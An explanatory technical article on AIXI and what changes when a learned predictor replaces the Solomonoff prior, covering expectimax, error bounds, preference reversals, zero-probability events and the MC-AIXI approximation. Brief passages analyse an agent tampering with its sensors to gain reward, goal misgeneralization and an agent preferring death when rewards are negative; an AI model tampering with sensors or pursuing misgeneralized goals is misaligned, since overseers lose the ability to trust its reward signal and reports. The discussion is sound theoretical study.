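# Approximating AIXI with a learned predictive model: what changes when the Solomonoff prior is replaced

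## What does AIXI prefer, and where does its prior come in?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that knows nothing about its world beforehand except that some computer program could produce it. The definition specifies which action the agent takes in every situation. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining two older theories. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act once it has the probabilities of the outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies those probabilities when they are unknown by averaging over all computable explanations of the data, with more weight on simpler ones. The combination has almost nothing to tune, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a later textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), calls it the theoretical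 gold standard for intelligent behaviour. No computer can run AIXI, so anyone who wants to build something like it has to replace Solomonoff's average with a computable predictor. How this affects the agent's choices depends on where the average enters the definition.

### Actions, percepts and value

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, h. *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018) gives the example of a robot in a maze with five actions (four moves and staying put). The robot loses 5 points for bumping into a wall and 1 for moving. One tile looks empty but gives 100 points at each step with some fixed probability. The robot observes only four bits at a time, so different places can look the same, and it has to use its history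 to tell them apart.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the current action. The true environment is written μ. The theory requires that a percept never depend on later actions, but it does not assume that situations recur or that the agent can undo its mistakes. An environment assigns no probability to actions. Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS* that actions are inputs to the environment, even though the usual notation makes them look like events being conditioned on.

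A policy π is a rule for choosing an action after each history. Its value is the total reward expected from following it. This expectation depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, so the same policy can have a high value under one model and a low value under another. Here we total the rewards over the next H steps, where H is the horizon. Many papers instead use an infinite horizon with discounting. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ below 1.

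### The expectimax equation

After a history h, number the coming steps from 1 to H, and write P for whatever model supplies the probabilities. The agent's next action is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\cdots\max_{a_H}\sum_{e_H}\,(r_1+\cdots+r_H)\;P(e_1\ldots e_H \mid h,\,a_1\ldots a_H)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost factor, P, is the probability of a particular string of future percepts if the agent takes a particular string of actions. It is a product of H one-step predictions. The bracket in front of it is the total reward in that future. The sum over the last percept averages over everything that could follow the last action, and the maximum to its left selects the best last action. The calculation then steps back one move, averages and maximises again, and repeats this until it reaches the present. This alternation is called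 expectimax.

The second action sits inside the sum over the first percept, so it can depend on that percept. The agent is therefore comparing contingency plans, and what it would learn along the way counts in a plan's favour. It also has to look beyond the next reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of chess with a reward only for winning a game, where an agent that maximised just the next reward would play very badly. But looking far ahead takes a lot of computation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) notes that the work in a direct calculation grows as the number of action-percept pairs raised to the power of the horizon. With five actions and sixteen possible percepts, ten steps already give about 10¹⁹ futures, even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly.

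Let V*(ha) be the expected reward if the agent takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. AIXI prefers a to another action b only in the sense that V*(ha) is greater than V*(hb). If the two are equal, it may take either. Multiplying all the values by the same positive constant doesn't change their order, which lets Hutter drop a normalising factor from the formula.

He also defines an ordering of whole policies. One policy ranks at least as high as another if its expected reward, computed with AIXI's own probabilities, is at least as high after every possible history. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way, because each has a higher expected reward than the other after some histories. AIXI ranks at least as high as every other policy because it is defined to maximize this expected reward.

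### One equation, three agents

Nothing in the equation so far says where P comes from. Three choices give three different agents.

If P is the true environment μ, the agent has nothing to learn and performs as well as any agent can in that environment, so it serves as a benchmark. If P is the universal mixture ξ, a weighted average of all computable environments, the agent is AIXI. If P is a learned model ρ, a computable predictor fitted to data, people can build the agent, at least if they also find a way to plan with less computation. Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation along these lines, using a mixture of context trees as the predictor and a sampled search in place of full expectimax. A large neural network is another candidate for ρ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes training huge sequence predictors on internet text as a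 resource-bounded approximation of universal compression.

The rewards, horizon, and arithmetic are the same in all three cases, so any difference in what the exact agents prefer must come from P.

This also limits the sense in which AIXI is optimal. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI earns the most reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, but not in every individual environment. The benchmark agent that knows μ will often beat it, especially early on.

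### The Solomonoff prior

The prior is the set of starting weights in that average. Each environment ν gets a weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. The universal mixture is then

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_n \mid a_1\ldots a_n)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_n \mid a_1\ldots a_n)$$

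Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the design of AIXI's prior to two old maxims. Epicurus taught people to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, so AIXI gives every computable environment some weight. Ockham preferred the simplest hypothesis, so the weights fall steeply as complexity increases.

For plain sequences, without actions, an equivalent way to define the prior is as the probability that a universal computer's output begins with a given string when coin flips supply its program. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so strings with short programs are more probable. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that this definition agrees with the weighted sum up to a constant factor, which is why authors use the two interchangeably.

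ξ is not an ordinary probability distribution, because the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, so Solomonoff's prior gives a positive probability to the string ending. The prior also depends on the programming language, because program lengths do. Switching languages changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for prediction in the long run but can matter a great deal for action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some universal priors keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

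The weights do not stay where they start. After each percept e, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability it gave to e, and divides by the probability the whole mixture gave to e:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Environments that predicted the percept well gain weight at the expense of the others. One that gave it probability zero drops out for good.

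### A worked example

Suppose an agent with a horizon of one step chooses between two levers, left and right, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Only two environments are possible. The first has a 1-bit description and the second a 3-bit description, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8, or 0.8 and 0.2 when normalized. The agent pulls left and receives 0. The table gives the probability of a reward of 1, which equals the expected reward because the only other reward is 0.

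| Lever | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixture before the pull | Mixture after the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Before the pull, the value of left is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and left ranks above right. Failure has probability 0.3 under environment 1, 0.9 under environment 2, and 0.42 under the mixture. After the pull fails, the weight of environment 1 falls to 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.42, about 0.57, the weight of environment 2 rises to about 0.43, and right ranks above left. The update reverses the preference by changing only the weights of the environments, and each environment's own predictions stay the same.

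An agent that knew it was in environment 2 would have pulled the right-hand lever from the start. An agent with a learned model ρ would assign its own value to each lever and rank the levers by those values.

With a horizon of two steps, the example also shows the benefit of alternating averages and maxima. Pulling left twice, regardless of the first result, has an expected total reward of 1.16. Pulling left and then switching to right if the first pull fails has an expected total of 1.23. Expectimax finds the second plan without a separate instruction to explore, because the predictions for step two already use the updated weights.

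### Measuring the gap between two predictors

Comparing any two of μ, ξ and ρ requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Most work in this field uses one of two measures.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 3/4, the distance for a single flip is 0.25.

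The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of a distribution p from a model q is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode data from p with a code designed for q. For the coin, it is about 0.21 bits. The measure is not symmetric, and if the roles are reversed, so that the coin is biased and the model gives each side probability 1/2, it is about 0.19 bits. It is infinite if the model assigns probability zero to an outcome that can happen.

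Over ten independent flips, the KL divergence is ten times as large, about 2.1 bits, while the total variation distance, which can never exceed 1, rises to about 0.60. The two distributions differ most on the event "at most six heads", which has a probability of 0.83 for the fair coin and 0.22 under the model. This matters for a planning agent because it has to evaluate sequences, and a modest error about one flip becomes a large error about a sequence.

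### The classical guarantee

The main reason to trust ξ is a bound on its total prediction error. Let μ be any computable environment, and let h with subscript k be the history before step k. For every number of steps n and every sequence of actions,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{e_k}\big(\mu(e_k\mid h_k a_k)-\xi(e_k\mid h_k a_k)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The reason fits on one line: ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is the true environment times its weight, so the mixture never gives a sequence less than w times its true probability. Veness and colleagues write out the rest of the proof. Since ξ is at least w times μ, the KL divergence of μ from ξ over the whole sequence is at most ln(1/w), which equals K(μ) ln 2. That divergence is the sum of the expected one-step divergences, and at each step the squared error is no larger than the one-step divergence in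 natural-log units. (For the coin, the squared errors add up to 0.125 and the divergence is 0.144.)

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the errors must approach zero in the long run. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected squared errors add up to at most 693 over an unlimited future, and at most about 69,300 steps can have an expected squared error above 0.01. Hutter's bound for binary sequences has an extra factor of one half because it counts the error on only one of the two symbols.

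Veness and colleagues prove a more general version for a mixture over any countable class of environments. For each environment in the class, the total error is at most that environment's ln(1/w) plus the KL divergence of μ from it, and the smallest such sum gives the tightest bound. A mixture over a smaller class can therefore still predict well if the class contains an environment close to μ. Otherwise, the KL term can keep growing with n, which weakens the guarantee.

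The bound covers predictions for the actions the agent actually takes. Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof, and that this changes once one asks about reward. An agent compares the action it takes with actions it passes over, and the bound does not guarantee that ξ is accurate about those. He concludes that the convergence of ξ to μ is not enough to establish that AIXI comes to behave like the agent that knows μ. In some environments, exact AIXI fails to do so.

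### Why nobody can compute the mixture

One can approximate ξ from below by running all programs in parallel for more and more steps, and adding a program's weight to a running total when it reproduces the history. The total approaches the true value, but we can't tell how close it is. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still reproduce the history later, and no general method can tell which programs will. Similarly, one can approximate K from above by finding shorter and shorter descriptions, but can't tell, in general, whether the latest is the shortest.

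A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimates can move up as well as down. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable, which means that an algorithm exists whose answers converge to the right one, though we can't tell from its output when they have reached it. Exact AIXI is not limit-computable, because when two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep swapping places forever and the choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem, and the paper shows that this version of AIXI is limit-computable.

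That result shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a time by which the answer will be good. Hutter's 2003 article describes a version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computation time is on the order of t · 2^l, so even a limit of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ times t. Work on agents that can be run in practice has instead used ρ, a predictor that returns a probability in reasonable time but keeps only as much of the theory as its training preserves.

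## What happens to AIXI's preferences when a learned model replaces the prior?

Putting a learned model ρ in place of the universal mixture ξ changes one symbol in the expectimax equation. The agent still maximises expected reward, but every probability in the calculation now comes from ρ. Written one step at a time, the value of action a after history h becomes

$$V_\rho^*(ha)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\Big[r+\max_{a'}V_\rho^*(hae\,a')\Big]$$

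where r is the reward contained in the percept e, and the value after the last step is zero. The model sets the weight of each percept in the sum. Because the same formula defines the value inside the bracket, the model also determines which action the plan assigns to each percept. A wrong prediction can therefore change the second move of a plan as well as the worth of the first.

The learned model ρ also has to reproduce the way the mixture ξ learns. ξ shifts weight between environments after each percept, but ρ may contain no list of environments, so it has to make the corresponding change in its predictions from the history alone. In the lever example, the ideal values after a failed pull on the left are 0.44 for left and 0.61 for right. An agent whose model underreacted to the failure and estimated them at 0.55 and 0.52 would pull left again.

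A learned model can change the probabilities without changing how the agent ranks its actions. The ranking depends on how far the model's errors shift one action's value relative to another's. Before the first pull, the value under the mixture is 0.58 for left and 0.50 for right. A model that assigns them 0.70 and 0.62 overestimates both by 0.12, so left still ranks higher. A model that assigns them 0.53 and 0.54 has smaller errors, 0.05 and 0.04, but ranks right higher because it underestimates left and overestimates right.

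*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests deliberately flawed models in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object. The researchers added noise to one group or the other in an otherwise perfect simulator, then gave each resulting model to the same planner. With two models whose total prediction error differed by 1%, the planner reached the goal in 97% and 37% of episodes. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total error, against −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. The planner reads only the relevant numbers, so by design errors in the others could not hurt it. The experiment shows how badly total error can mislead, but it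 is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary learned models.

Which errors are harmless also depends on the reward. When Wang and colleagues changed the task so that colour determined which of two goals was real, the ranking of the models reversed. Training does not usually account for this dependence. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the problem as an objective mismatch, because models are trained to predict their data well rather than to support good control.

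### The margin

Suppose the learned model misjudges the value of every policy by at most b. If policy π is better than policy π′ by more than 2b under the mixture, then

$$V_\rho^{\pi}\;\ge\;V_\xi^{\pi}-b\;>\;V_\xi^{\pi'}+b\;\ge\;V_\rho^{\pi'}$$

and the learned model ranks them the same way. Take two policies with values 0.60 and 0.55. With b = 0.02, the model puts the first at 0.58 or more and the second at 0.57 or less, so the order is safe. With b = 0.03, it could put the first at 0.57 and the second at 0.58, and the agent would choose the worse policy. The same margin applies to single actions. An action's value is the value of the best plan that starts with it, and the maximum of several numbers, each off by at most b, is itself off by at most b.

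The margin is for the worst case, in which both errors are as large as possible and have opposite signs. The model that overrated both levers by 0.12 still ranked them correctly, even though its 2b was 0.24, three times the gap between the levers.

If the model reverses the order of two policies, their expected rewards under the mixture differ by at most 2b, so the agent loses at most that much by choosing the worse one. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) derives this bound by splitting the loss into the model's error about the best policy, its error about the chosen policy, and the planner's shortfall from the best plan under ρ. If b is 0.03 and the planner stops within 0.01 of the best plan, the loss is at most 0.07. The bound involves the model's error on only two policies, but the planner's choice isn't known in advance, so in practice b has to hold for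 every candidate. How small b can be depends on the training loss and on what the training data cover, and b tends to grow with the horizon.

Some safety designs compare a single value with a fixed threshold, for instance to hand control to a human mentor when the agent's best expected return is low. Only one estimate can be wrong in this comparison, so with exact planning the margin is b instead of 2b. The margin also grows with the range of possible returns. Suwandi considers returns between −L and 1, where a large L makes the agent avoid bad outcomes, and this range multiplies the margin by L + 1. An error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2 when L is 9.

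### A near tie

The 2b limit applies to expected reward averaged over all the environments in the mixture, but the agent acts in only one of them. Suwandi shows how much the average can differ from the result in a single environment, using an agent that acts once. In the first environment, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives none. The second environment reverses these rewards. Each environment has a weight of 1/2, so both actions have an expected reward of 0.5 under the mixture, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by taking action 0. The learned model agrees with the mixture about action 0 but puts the chance of a reward from action 1 at 0.5 + δ. An agent using this model takes action 1 for any δ > 0.

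If the training data contain both actions equally often, the excess log loss of this model is

$$\eta=-\tfrac14\log_2(1-4\delta^2)$$

For δ = 0.01, that is about 0.00014 bits per episode. Both actions have an expected reward of 0.5 under the mixture, so the switch doesn't change the expected reward. But the switch makes the agent lose the whole reward in the first environment and gain it in the second.

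The ideal agent took action 0 only because of the tie-breaking rule, and it would have earned nothing in the second environment, which is why the average loss is zero. But the example refutes the stronger claim that an agent with a nearly perfect model will do nearly as well as AIXI in whatever environment it is in. If earning nothing counts as a failure, changing the model raises the probability of failure in the first environment from zero to one. Exact ties may be unusual, but an agent with a small preference for one action faces the same problem once the model's error is larger than the gap between the actions' values.

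### The model also predicts the reward

In AIXI, the reward is part of the percept, so a model that predicts percepts also predicts reward. Learned world models often predict reward with a separate component. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, recorded 872 episodes of people piloting a simulated lunar lander, trained a model on 750 of them and kept the rest for validation. One part of the network predicts the lander's observations, and another reads the network's internal state and predicts the reward. The planner samples 384 sequences of 25 actions at a time and scores them using only the predicted reward and the predicted chance that the episode ends.

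*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates the reward predictor's own error from the error in the predicted states it receives as input. A reward predictor that is accurate on real states can still assign the wrong reward to a predicted one.

In one of Smolyanskiy and Shock's training runs, the model's loss on held-out data kept falling while the planner's actual return peaked at about 153 near epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380. Other runs with the same data and settings did not collapse, and none of the 108 summary statistics they screened reliably predicted which runs would. The cause is unknown and may not be the reward predictor, but a falling prediction loss did not guarantee that the model still ranked actions well.

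Work on robots gives more direct examples. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a video model predicting a successful grasp where the real gripper fails, which gives the learning algorithm a false success signal. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a cube would attach itself to the robot's arm after a missed grasp. Better search cannot fix this, because it only finds the maximum of the wrong values more reliably. In the second paper, retraining the model on the planner's own attempts, including the failures, and then retraining the planner raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6%.

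An agent with a model that mispredicts rewards pursues the wrong thing while still maximising expected reward under that model. Suppose the maze robot's model predicts the 100 points on the wrong tile. The robot goes there and waits, and to an observer it seems to want to be on that tile. This closely resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. The comparison is partly justified because the process that generates rewards is part of AIXI's environment, and the agent has to learn about it as it learns about everything else. If the prior gives too much weight to a wrong account of that process, the agent can even end up avoiding the experiences that would correct the error.

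The reply is that the robot's goal is still total reward, but it is mistaken about where the reward comes from. In principle one can test this, because an agent with a false belief changes course when it encounters the evidence, provided its model responds to evidence, while an agent with a different goal does not. The test fails if the false belief keeps the agent from ever encountering the evidence. It is also unclear how to apply the test to a network whose training shaped its actions directly, since such a network may have no separate parts for beliefs and goals. An agent that runs expectimax on ρ has separate beliefs and goals by construction, and the fault is in ρ.

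### Events with zero probability

A predicted probability of zero has a different effect from one that is somewhat too high or too low. The probability of a whole future is the product of one-step predictions, so if the model gives an event zero probability, every future containing that event drops out of the agent's expected reward, however large the reward or loss in it.

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001, while a safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action has an expected reward of about −0.50, so the agent should choose the safe one. If the learned model gives the −1,000 outcome zero probability, the risky action's expected reward becomes 0.50 and the agent takes it. AIXI never gives a future zero probability. Suwandi notes that a universal mixture gives every finite string of percepts some probability, because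 one of its environments is a fair coin, which can produce any string.

Training discourages a model from assigning zero probability to an event, but only where there are data. If the event can occur in the training data, a model that rules it out has an infinite excess log loss. If the behaviour policy never reaches the history and action in question, the loss does not constrain the prediction there. Many neural networks never output an exact zero, but replacing a probability of 0.001 with 10⁻¹² has almost the same effect on the plan as replacing it with zero, and a planner that samples a few thousand futures will almost certainly never sample the accident. Wang and colleagues found that learned models were systematically biased about rare events that decided the outcome of a task. Such events add little to the average error, so training does little to correct the model's predictions of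 them.

If the whole model assigned probability zero to an event that then happens, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, so it doesn't define the next prediction. The agent then acts on whatever ρ outputs.

### The missing probability

Solomonoff's mixture ξ gives the possible next percepts probabilities that sum to less than one, whereas a neural network's probabilities normally sum to exactly one. Replacing ξ with such a network therefore removes the shortfall, and the effect on the agent's preferences depends on what the shortfall represented.

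In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further percepts. They prove that each policy's value is the same as if this probability led to a state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is always 0. If the other rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids an action certain to kill it as long as another action can bring a positive reward. If the other rewards are all negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes such an action whenever it can.

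Ordinarily, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, because every policy collects the constant equally often. When the agent can die, policies that survive longer collect it more often, so adding it can reverse the ranking of policies. If the model's probabilities add up to one and the horizon is fixed, the constant doesn't affect the ranking.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose reading the missing share as ignorance instead. A program that stops predicting may be a defective predictor of a world that carries on. On this reading, the mixture represents a set of probability distributions, which includes every way of dividing the missing share among the possible continuations. To choose actions under this set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value that here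 equals the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. In effect, this assigns the missing share to the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the values are the same as under termination.

One of their examples shows how the two readings differ. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a missing probability of 1/2. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t, so a constant reward of 1 has a total value of 1. Under termination, always taking the risky action has a value of 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Under ignorance, suppose that 1 is the lowest possible reward. The risky policy then also gets at least 1 per step after the predictions stop, which adds at least another 2/3. Its total is at least 4/3, so it is better than the safe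 policy. Normalising the model, by dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, removes the danger.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination, with reward 0 afterwards | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, with a lowest reward of 1 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Normalised model | 1 | 2 | Risky |

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Their reading has a computational advantage, because an algorithm can approximate the worst-case values from below if the utilities themselves allow it. This generally fails under the termination reading when some rewards are negative.

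For actions the agent takes often, the difference may matter less than the table suggests. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the agent's actual sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of the missing probability approaches zero even if the danger is real. The agent only observes histories in which it survived, so it grows more confident that it is safe, and its predictions approach those of a normalised model. Its estimates for other actions need not change. An AIXI agent that has always stayed back from a cliff can still expect a jump to kill it. A normalised model cannot express this unless its designer adds a special percept for death and chooses a reward for it. Suwandi mentions this option but warns that it changes the formal environment, so the proofs need rechecking. His results cover only environments that keep producing percepts.

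### Goals about things the agent cannot observe

Everything so far assumes that the reward is in the percept. An agent that cares only about its percepts has a reason to tamper with its sensors, and some researchers have tried to define its goal over the state of the world instead. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) does this by moving the reward inside the sum over programs. For each future it considers, the agent weighs actions by

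$$\sum_{q}U(q,a_1\ldots a_H)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where q runs over the programs that reproduce the percepts, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and U is a utility function that can inspect everything that happens inside the program, including what the agent never sees.

U is evaluated on programs, so it can't be applied to a learned model that outputs only the probabilities of percepts. Suppose a robot's task is to put a parcel in a locker, and its camera shows only the closed door. In one program the parcel is inside, and in another it has fallen behind the locker. If both programs predict the same images, training on images can't favour one over the other, even though U gives them opposite scores.

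A model with internal states partly solves this problem. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent first learn the single most probable program for its history, then average utility over the hidden states possible under that program. Suppose utility is 1 if the parcel is inside and 0 otherwise. If the program gives a 0.9 chance that the parcel is inside, the expected utility is 0.9. Another program that predicts the camera input equally well might give 0.2. The designer also has to specify "parcel" and "inside" before the model exists, for example with descriptions or images, and then match the specification to something in the learned model. Hibbard acknowledges that the specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He expects the approach to work only where designers already know something about the environment.

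Exact AIXI avoids part of this difficulty because its mixture contains the true program if the world is computable. If the world is too complex to be in the mixture, U scores only approximations, which the agent has selected for predicting percepts well. A mistaken prediction about an observed reward raises the loss when the data contain that reward, but a mistake about the parcel behind the locker may never affect the loss, and an agent with η = 0 can still make it.

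## How did the first practical approximation work, and how well did it do?

Veness and colleagues built an agent called MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), or MC-AIXI for short. Its learned model ρ comes from context tree weighting, a data compression method, and a sampled search called ρUCT replaces exact expectimax. Here ρ is a Bayesian mixture, like ξ, but over a class of environments regular enough that a program can compute the average exactly.

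### Predicting the next bit

The agent encodes its history in binary. In the Cheese Maze, one of its test problems, each step adds 11 bits: two for the action, four for the observation and five for the reward. The model predicts the percept (the observation and reward together) one bit at a time, and multiplies the probabilities of the bits to get the probability of the percept.

A prediction suffix tree predicts a bit from the bits just before it. The path through the tree starts at the root and follows the branch for the most recent bit, then the branch for the bit before that, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In the paper's example, the history 1110 leads down branch 0, then branch 1, to a leaf with the value 0.3. If the last bit were 1, the path would end after one branch. A tree can therefore use a long context only where it helps.

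The probability at a leaf comes from counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed that leaf's context so far, the leaf gives the next bit a probability of

$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. It starts at 1/2, moves to 3/4 after a single 1, and to 5/6 after two.

### Averaging over every tree

Nobody knows beforehand which tree suits the environment, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D. Each tree T has a prior weight of 2^−Γ(T), where Γ(T) is the number of bits needed to encode its shape. The code has a 1 for each branching node and a 0 for each leaf above the maximum depth. A leaf at the maximum depth needs no bit because it cannot branch. With D = 2 there are five trees. The one that ignores the context takes one bit, so its weight is 1/2, and the other four take three bits each, so each has a weight of 1/8.

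Each extra level squares the number of trees and adds one, so there are already 458,330 of them at depth 5. MC-AIXI used depths from 32 to 96. Context tree weighting gets the exact average from a single full tree by storing a probability at every node n:

$$P_w(n)=\begin{cases}P_{KT}(n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at the maximum depth}\\[4pt] \tfrac12 P_{KT}(n)+\tfrac12 P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

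P_KT(n) is the probability that the KT estimator assigns to all the bits that followed context n, and n0 and n1 are the two nodes below n. The first term of the sum covers the trees that stop at n, and the second covers those that branch there. The value at the root is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

In an example with D = 1 and the history 01010, the first bit serves only as context. There are only two trees, one that ignores the previous bit and one that uses it, and each has a prior weight of 1/2.

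| Node | Bits that followed | P_KT | P_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous bit was 0 | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Previous bit was 1 | 0, 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Root | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/128 | 21/256 |

The root's value is ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 3/8 × 3/8 = 21/256. To predict the next bit, we suppose it is a 1 and recompute the root, which gives 33/512. The ratio of the new value to the old is 11/14, so the mixture puts the chance of a 1 at about 0.79. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After four bits, the tree that ignores the context has weight 1/7 and puts the chance of a 1 at 1/2, while the tree that uses the context has weight 6/7 and puts it at 5/6.

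A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the maximum depth D, so the work per bit is proportional to D, even though the number of trees in the average is doubly exponential in D.

To turn this compressor into a model of an environment, Veness and colleagues added action bits to the context but left them out of the counts, so the model conditions on actions without predicting them. They also gave each bit of the percept its own context tree (nine trees in the Cheese Maze) to keep statistics about reward bits separate from those about observation bits. The earlier agent in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) used one tree for everything. The version with separate trees performed no worse and sometimes slightly better.

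### Sampling futures instead of summing over them

Exact expectimax in the Cheese Maze, with 11 bits per step and a horizon of eight steps, would have to cover 2⁸⁸ encoded futures, about 3 × 10²⁶, whereas ρUCT samples a few hundred. ρUCT adapts UCT, a search method that had already worked well in computer Go, by replacing game states with whole histories.

The search grows a tree of possible histories from the present one. Each simulation starts at the root and picks an action. If some action is still untried at that point, the search tries it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value of

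$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{H(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

where V̂(ha) is the average total reward of earlier simulations through that action, H is the number of steps left, rewards lie between α and β, and N counts visits. The first term favours actions that have done well and the second favours actions with few visits. The constant C sets the balance. The model ρ then samples a percept, and the process repeats until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the tree. From there it takes random actions up to the horizon, and the total reward updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the search returns the action with the best average.

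The context trees keep updating during a simulation, so predictions for the third imagined step take account of the first two. This preserves AIXI's tendency to favour informative actions within the horizon. Afterwards the program reverses the updates so that the trees reflect only the real history, which takes less work than copying them for each simulation.

As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the expectimax values under ρ. With unlimited search, any remaining error in the agent's values would come from the model.

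### What the new equation gives up

Written out for a history h and H future steps, the two agents choose

$$\text{AIXI:}\quad \arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\cdots\max_{a_H}\sum_{e_H}(r_1+\cdots+r_H)\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h,e_1\ldots e_H)$$

$$\text{MC-AIXI:}\quad \arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\cdots\max_{a_H}\sum_{e_H}(r_1+\cdots+r_H)\sum_{T}2^{-\Gamma(T)}\,P_T(h,e_1\ldots e_H)$$

Here ν(h, e₁…e_H) and P_T(h, e₁…e_H) are the probabilities of all the percepts, past and planned, given the actions. T now stands for a set of trees, one for each percept bit.

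The class of environments has shrunk the most. AIXI averages over all computable environments, while MC-AIXI averages only over those that can be predicted from a fixed window of recent bits. If the agent's first percept determines where the reward is, no tree can represent that dependence once the percept has left the window. A 96-bit window covers 24 steps in a 4×4 grid world with four bits per step. In the agent's Pacman game, which uses 26 bits per step, it covers only the current action, three full earlier steps and part of a fourth. Suwandi shows that a limited context sets a minimum excess log loss η that training cannot lower.

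Tree size is also a crude substitute for description length. Suppose the next bit is 1 exactly when the last 20 bits contain an odd number of ones. A one-line program can express this rule, so the Solomonoff prior gives it substantial weight. But a suffix tree needs a separate leaf for each of about a million contexts, and its shape alone takes about two million bits to encode. The agent would also have to see each context before that context's leaf could predict better than chance.

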